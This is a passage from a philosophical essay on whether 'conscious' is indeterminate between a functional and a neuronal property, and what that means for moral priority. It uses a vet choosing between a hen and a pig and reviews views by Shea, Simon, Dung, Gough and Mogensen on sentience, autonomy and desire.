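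Their argument works only if there is a fact about who is conscious. If "conscious" referred to N, it would not be luck that we have N, because each species' word would refer to its own mechanism, just as "here" always refers to the speaker's location. The argument therefore can't show that "conscious" refers to F. But favoring N does treat our own mechanism as special without giving a reason, and the bird doesn't lack any function that would justify doing so. The impartiality argument is an objection to this kind of favoritism.

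The argument replaces an arbitrary choice with a moral premise that someone who takes no side on consciousness need not accept. It also proves more than the permissive principle requires. If the difference between N and N* can never justify a difference in priority, then interests that register in F deserve priority whether "conscious" refers to F or to N. An agent who accepts this has replaced the higher priority principle with a principle about F. If hens have F, their moral status is then no longer indeterminate, and she no longer needs a blocking principle for them.

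The argument needs a further step to cover an ordinary hen, because we owe the reasoning bird a justification it could accept, but a hen cannot ask for one. A rule that gave priority only to beings able to reason about ethics would be fair between us and the bird, but it would exclude hens, pigs and human infants. Most people will reject that rule because they think infants matter even though they cannot reason. That is a good reply, but it relies on a view about infants, not on impartiality between us and the bird.

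It is also unclear how much two reasoners must share. Suppose the bird has a fine-grained workspace that works in roughly the human way, and an octopus then evolves the same powers of reasoning with only a coarse-grained one. We could not defend a fine-grained standard to the octopus any better than we could defend N to the bird, so we would have to choose a looser property. A reasoning machine with a stranger design would force us to loosen it again, perhaps until it included systems that nobody believes are conscious. Someone could try to stop this by saying that we owe justifications only to beings that actually exist, but then we would owe none to the bird, which is also hypothetical.

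## Views on which no blocking principle is needed

Anyone who decides that the functional property F matters in itself no longer needs a blocking principle. Some philosophers do without one by denying that "conscious" is indeterminate between F and the neuronal mechanism N. On their view, the vet is at worst ignorant of whether the hen is conscious. Others deny that an animal's moral priority depends on consciousness, so the vet can leave that question open and still know which animal to treat.

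### Letting successful inferences decide

Of these views, Nicholas Shea's gives up the least, because it keeps both type-B materialism and the higher priority principle. Birch explains it by returning to the person who talks about "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose she also uses the phrase to make predictions, such as that someone will soon pick up the litter in a street because it is in that sort of neighbourhood. If low deprivation explains why she is usually right, and low gun ownership does not, then her phrase refers to low deprivation, even if the two always go together where she lives. In Shea's words, a concept refers to "whatever property underpins the successful inductions in which it is deployed".

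Birch objects that F and N explain our successful inferences about human consciousness equally well, because N is how the human brain produces F. Low deprivation and low gun ownership are not related in this way, so Shea's test can separate them.

Inferences about animals without N can't break the tie, because counting them as successes assumes that such animals can be conscious. Birch compares this to a circle that Matthias Michel found in research on fish pain. To test whether different nervous systems can produce pain, we need to know whether animals with those systems feel it, but to know that, we must already know whether those systems can produce it.

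A defender of Shea could look for the missing evidence in humans. Suppose a stroke destroys part of a patient's cortex and other tissue takes over its work, so that she has F without the usual mechanism. Our inferences about her memory and imagination still succeed, and F explains why. Birch could reply that a slightly looser description of N would also cover her, or that her testimony, like that of Papineau's silicon doppelganger, would not settle the matter. The case would help Shea most if recovered brains varied so much that no neuronal description fitted them all.

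### Whether consciousness can be borderline

Many people feel that there must be a fact about whether the hen is conscious, because they think of consciousness as a light that is either on or off. The hen's experience might be faint, but "a dim light is still a definite light", in the words of the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*.

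Two philosophers have turned this feeling into an argument. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, Antony (2008) states four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything. He argues that nobody can meet all of them for conscious states, and extends the conclusion to conscious creatures. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon replies that Antony's conditions are too weak as stated and probably too strong as intended, since even "bald" might then not count as vague.

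Simon's own argument starts from the claim that for every borderline case, there is some description from which a competent speaker would see why it is borderline. If we hear that a man is five foot ten, for example, we can see why he is borderline tall. Simon's other premise is that zombies, which are physically just like us but have no experience, are conceivable. Consider an extinct animal whose cortex was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. Even if someone described every cell in its brain, we could still conceive of an animal that fitted the description and felt nothing, so the description wouldn't show us that the extinct animal was a borderline case of consciousness. Simon argues by elimination that no other description would either, and concludes that "conscious" has no borderline cases. He allows that experiences can be more or less intense, and that it can be vague whether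 an experience is a pain or a tickle.

This argument challenges type-B materialists, who usually accept that zombies are conceivable. Schwitzgebel would answer that it sets too high a standard for conceiving of borderline cases. But even if Simon is right, he has ruled out only mild indeterminacy. He distinguishes borderline cases from indeterminate ones with an example from Saul Kripke. If nothing about how people have used the word "plus" settles how it applies to new sums, then "plus" is indeterminate, but few people would call it vague. Similarly, "conscious" could have no borderline cases and still be indeterminate between F and N.

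Simon adds in a footnote that if consciousness is sharp, the materialist's difficulty in finding a single referent "gets even harder". Scientists describe the workspace and its neuronal mechanism in vague terms, and each vague description fits many slightly different precise properties. If "conscious" must refer to exactly one precise property, the vet has far more than two candidates and no better way to choose among them.

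Sharp consciousness is also hard to reconcile with gradual development. Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, reports an example from Philip Goff. If an embryo is not conscious and a baby is, there must be an exact moment when consciousness begins, but no single small change in the embryo seems important enough to start it. Goff's solution is panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that dualists who think vagueness belongs only to language must say that it is never vague whether something is conscious. Perkins also argues, in a dissertation, that strong forms of dualism rule out borderline consciousness. Dung lists Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* among works that present arguments for indeterminacy, but warns that many authors on the list do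 not accept that consciousness is indeterminate.

### If consciousness is not physical

Unlike sharpness alone, dualism gives the vet a reason to think that "conscious" refers to one property. The non-physical property dualists believe in fits our natural beliefs about consciousness, and neither F nor N does. Birch points out that this is true whether the property affects the body or only accompanies what the brain does.

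Russellian monists can say much the same. They hold that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that this inner nature is consciousness or something that consciousness consists of. If so, natural beliefs about consciousness are true of a real property, and the concept of consciousness has something definite to refer to.

If either view is right, there is a fact about the hen, and the vet can treat the question as ordinary uncertainty, though she may never learn the answer. Suppose a non-physical property accompanies either everything with F or only things with N. The hen would behave the same way in both cases if the property had no effects, and human patients could not help the vet decide because they have both F and N. Dualists must also explain how such a property could exist in a world where physical events seem to have only physical causes.

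If particles have simple experiences, Russellian monists must also explain how those experiences combine into the experience of a whole animal. The vet needs to know whether the hen feels its injury, and learning that every particle in the hen feels something wouldn't tell her. Birch warns that the original difficulty could return here. A monist might say that a whole animal is conscious if it has whatever property people track when they apply the concept of consciousness to themselves. Both F and N would then be candidates again.

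### Dung's defence of sentience

A physicalist can also deny the indeterminacy by rejecting type-B materialism. Dung does this in reply to François Kammerer, who argues from indeterminacy that consciousness has no special moral importance. Dung uses "sentience" for the capacity for any conscious experience, and "sentientism" for the view that sentience matters morally. He states the argument as follows.

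1. For a wide range of beings, there is no fact about whether they are sentient.
2. If sentientism is true and there is no such fact for a wide range of beings, then there is also no fact about whether those beings have moral status.
3. It is not the case that, for a wide range of beings, there is no fact about whether they have moral status.

It follows that sentientism is false.

Dung notes that the second premise is safe only if sentience is the sole source of moral status. Someone who thinks preferences also count could say that the hen's preferences give it moral status whether or not it is sentient. But sentience would then matter little in the cases people argue about. This reply doesn't work against Birch's version, because that version concerns how much priority the hen's interests deserve. The third premise rests on the role of moral status in deliberation. If moral status were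 widely indeterminate, our obligations would be too, and settling them by defining "sentient" one way or another would make them arbitrary.

Dung disputes the first premise, which Kammerer supports with Birch's argument about F and N. That argument assumes type-B materialism, whereas Dung recommends type-A physicalism, on which we already think of consciousness in functional or physical terms. On this view, our concept of consciousness comes with beliefs that help determine what it refers to. For example, we believe that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, that a machine that only looks up its responses in a table is not conscious, and that a brain as complex and interconnected as ours is normally enough for consciousness. "Conscious" refers to a functional property if most such beliefs concern function, and to a neuronal one if most concern neurons.

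He offers two reasons to expect few indeterminate cases. First, the concept of consciousness might work like the concept of water. People first identified water as a clear, odourless liquid, and the word refers to the chemical structure that most samples of that liquid share. If "conscious" similarly refers to a natural kind, most beings will clearly belong to that kind or clearly fall outside it. Second, people believe that consciousness is not widely indeterminate, and an analysis of how they use the concept should reflect that belief.

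The comparison with water still leaves a choice between F and N, because both could be natural kinds with hardly any borderline members, and the hen could clearly belong to only one of them. If anything, the comparison favours N, because "water" refers to what the samples are made of, not to whatever looks and behaves like them. The appeal to analysis depends on which beliefs matter most. Dung's examples about reports and look-up tables favour F, while the one about complex brains is compatible with either.

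Birch considers a related possibility from David Lewis, that "conscious" might have two determinate senses. A being would be conscious in the first sense if it had some state that plays a certain role, and in the second only if it had the state that plays that role in humans. The hen might be conscious only in the first sense, and the vet would then have to decide which sense matters morally. Birch treats this as a different problem from indeterminate reference, and it seems easier, since the vet could decide it by moral argument.

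Dung accepts that some borderline cases will remain, because features such as the number of systems a workspace serves vary continuously. He thinks this is harmless, since morality is vague anyway. For example, if you ought to give $10 to charity every month but are not obliged to give a million, there is no exact cent at which the obligation ends. He also argues that every rival account of moral status has borderline cases.

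If he is right, the vet doesn't need a blocking principle for the hen. She may not know what an analysis of the concept would show, but she can assign probabilities to the possible results. She would still need a rule for the few species on the border, for which Birch thinks the lexical-priority or extra-weight principle might be adequate.

Dung argues against type-B materialism indirectly. He claims that it can't be combined with both the moral importance of sentience and the determinacy of most moral status, and that it is the most contentious of the three. Birch's warning about wishful thinking applies to only part of this argument. Dung can fairly treat the moral importance of sentience as evidence, since judgements about many particular cases support it. The determinacy of most moral status is harder to treat as evidence, because he defends it mainly by pointing to the trouble ethics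 would face without it. A blocking principle that worked would remove much of that trouble, so someone who finds one acceptable can reject determinacy and keep type-B materialism. Type-A physicalists also have to explain why zombies seem conceivable to so many people.

### Taking consciousness out of the decision

Kammerer's other argument for setting consciousness aside is that, if physicalism is true, introspection misleads us about consciousness by presenting it as irreducible. Introspection is also how we seem to know that pain is bad. Kammerer concludes that we should trust the impression that experience has special value no more than other moral impressions, some of which have been badly wrong, such as the ancient Greeks' impression that slavery was acceptable.

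Dung holds that introspection misleads us only when it presents consciousness as non-physical, and sums up the judgement that pain is bad in Luke Muehlhauser's words: "Whatever this is, this is really bad." This answers Kammerer because the judgement doesn't depend on what pain is, but it is in tension with Dung's reply to the indeterminacy argument. That reply relies on a concept with descriptive beliefs attached, whereas in the judgement about badness, "this" just refers to a state, which in humans has both F and N. Dung would need to show that the beliefs attached to "conscious" also determine what "this" refers to when we judge that it is bad.

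Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion to Kammerer's from a different theory. In earlier work that Gough describes, Carruthers held a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which few animals are conscious. He argued that animals can still suffer and have their desires frustrated, that this is enough for sympathy, and that we can want to help a creature without imagining its inner life. On this view, the vet compares how badly each injury frustrates the animal's desires and gives the hen the dose if its desires are frustrated more.

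Papineau's discussion of the doppelganger suggests another way to do without a blocking principle, although his own argument is about what our concepts refer to. If the doppelganger definitely feels as it does, and the only unsettled matter is whether our word "conscious" applies to it, the vet could ignore the word and ask what the hen's state is like. But she would still need a reason to think that a state of that kind matters, and someone who sides with F must provide the same reason.

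Defenders of these views have to explain why doctors anaesthetise patients before surgery, and why it seems worse for a locked-in patient to be unhappy than for a comatose patient to have some unconscious counterpart of unhappiness. Carruthers could answer that general anaesthesia and coma also remove desires, so these cases don't show that experience itself is what matters. That answer is reasonable for hospital patients but less convincing for a program that learns from reward signals, because the program represents some outcomes as bad and tries to avoid them. Someone who thinks frustrated desires are enough for a moral claim has to either accept that the program has one or say what its goals lack.

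### Moral status as a guide to consciousness

Gough keeps the link between consciousness and moral status but reverses part of the explanation. On his "moral option", moral facts help determine which beings are conscious. His main evidence is the dispute over fish pain. Scientists on both sides agree that fish have a state that makes them avoid damage, competes with other motives, responds to painkillers and changes their later behaviour. They disagree about how closely fish must resemble humans for that state to be pain. Some researchers say they choose criteria that reflect pain's function, which is to avoid damage. Yet they also ask whether fish will give something up to get a painkiller, which would not help them avoid damage. Gough thinks these researchers are looking for signs that the state is bad for the fish, and so are already using moral considerations.

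Gough compares this to what makes something a teapot. An object's shape and resistance to heat make it a teapot, but those features count because of how people make tea. Moral facts might similarly explain why certain features of a brain count as consciousness, even if those features are entirely physical. On the version he prefers, a being is conscious if it is a suitable object of a kind of imaginative empathy that engages our moral concern, and its moral status is part of what makes it suitable.

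On this view, the reasoning bird could help settle what "conscious" refers to. If we can't justify to a bird with a different neuronal mechanism why we favour N, that may be a reason to count F as consciousness. On Birch's account, such an argument could show only that F matters morally. But Gough's proposal means that the vet can't wait for a purely scientific answer about the hen before she thinks about its moral status. And if moral facts are indeterminate, that may make consciousness indeterminate too. Gough resists this by comparing an undecided moral question to the height of an unmeasured mountain, which is definite even though nobody knows it.

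He thinks that an unconscious being could matter morally, though it might matter in a different way from a conscious one. In his view, people in comas have moral status, and rainforests may have it because they have interests.

Other philosophers think consciousness can add to a being's moral claims but is not their only source. According to Gough, Gwen Bradford argues that something good for a being has more value if the being is consciously aware of it. If so, the hen's relief has some value whether or not she is conscious, and consciousness would multiply that value. If the multiplier were small, the vet would face few cases that need a judgement call, but she would face none only if consciousness added nothing.

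### Autonomy, desires and their own doubtful cases

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can also give a being moral status. He imagines Artemis, who might be a robot or an alien. She reflects on what is worth doing, reaches mostly accurate conclusions and acts on them, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. But she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Most theories of welfare require some capacity for feeling, so on those theories nothing can make her life go better or worse for her.

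Mogensen thinks we could still wrong Artemis. If you secretly add meat to a vegan housemate's stew, you wrong her even if the protein does her good, because you have overridden her choice. Respecting people's choices is therefore more than caring about their welfare, and he sees no reason to limit that respect to beings that have welfare. Killing any number of agents like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry also seems clearly wrong. If Artemis is conscious, she resembles David Chalmers's Vulcan. Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone explains why killing a Vulcan is wrong, since a creature with only one simple experience would have little or no special status.

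This doesn't help the vet choose between her patients. Mogensen accepts that many animals, presumably including pigs and hens, have claims based on their welfare but none based on autonomy. Autonomy by itself wouldn't give a robot a claim to her help either, because the duty to provide aid depends on welfare, whereas autonomy mainly gives others a reason not to interfere. For example, someone who needs money for food has a claim on us that someone who wants money to give to a church does not, even if the second person cares more about the church than about eating.

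Autonomy may also depend on consciousness. Mogensen discusses the possibility that rational self-government requires a global workspace, which is one candidate for F. He is also drawn to the view that seeing something justifies a belief partly because of what the experience is like. Patients with blindsight can often guess correctly about objects they don't consciously see, but they do not seem justified in believing that the objects are there. If autonomy requires justified beliefs and justified beliefs require consciousness, then there may be no fact about whether a robot with F but not N is autonomous. One could say that an unconscious being can be autonomous but that its autonomy doesn't matter. Mogensen worries that this would be a prejudice against the unconscious, since it would give weight to interference with a conscious being's choices but not to the same interference with an unconscious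 being's.

Autonomy has borderline cases even when consciousness is set aside. An autonomous agent must be reasonably good at judging reasons and finding out facts, and there is no exact point at which she becomes good enough. Dung argues that if physicalism is true, preferences and any other plausible basis for moral status also have borderline cases. This indeterminacy is probably mild, because it affects only beings near the threshold.

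Desires may have a more serious kind of indeterminacy. Mogensen distinguishes being disposed to bring something about from wanting it in a sense that involves a positive feeling or other affective response. Humans usually have both, but a robot might have only the first. If it is unsettled which of these "desire" means, a rule based on desires may give no answer for a whole class of machines, just as a rule based on consciousness gives none for hens.

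With "desire", however, we can describe both senses and argue about which one matters. Mogensen discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, although he doesn't enjoy it and sees nothing good in it. His disposition doesn't make turning on radios sensible, and it seems to give us little reason to help him find more of them. This counts against giving moral weight to bare dispositions, but we have no similar argument to settle whether "conscious" refers to F or to N. If an affective response has to be felt, though, the vet must again ask whether the hen feels anything. She can avoid that question by appealing to desires only if she can say what an affective response is without mentioning experience.
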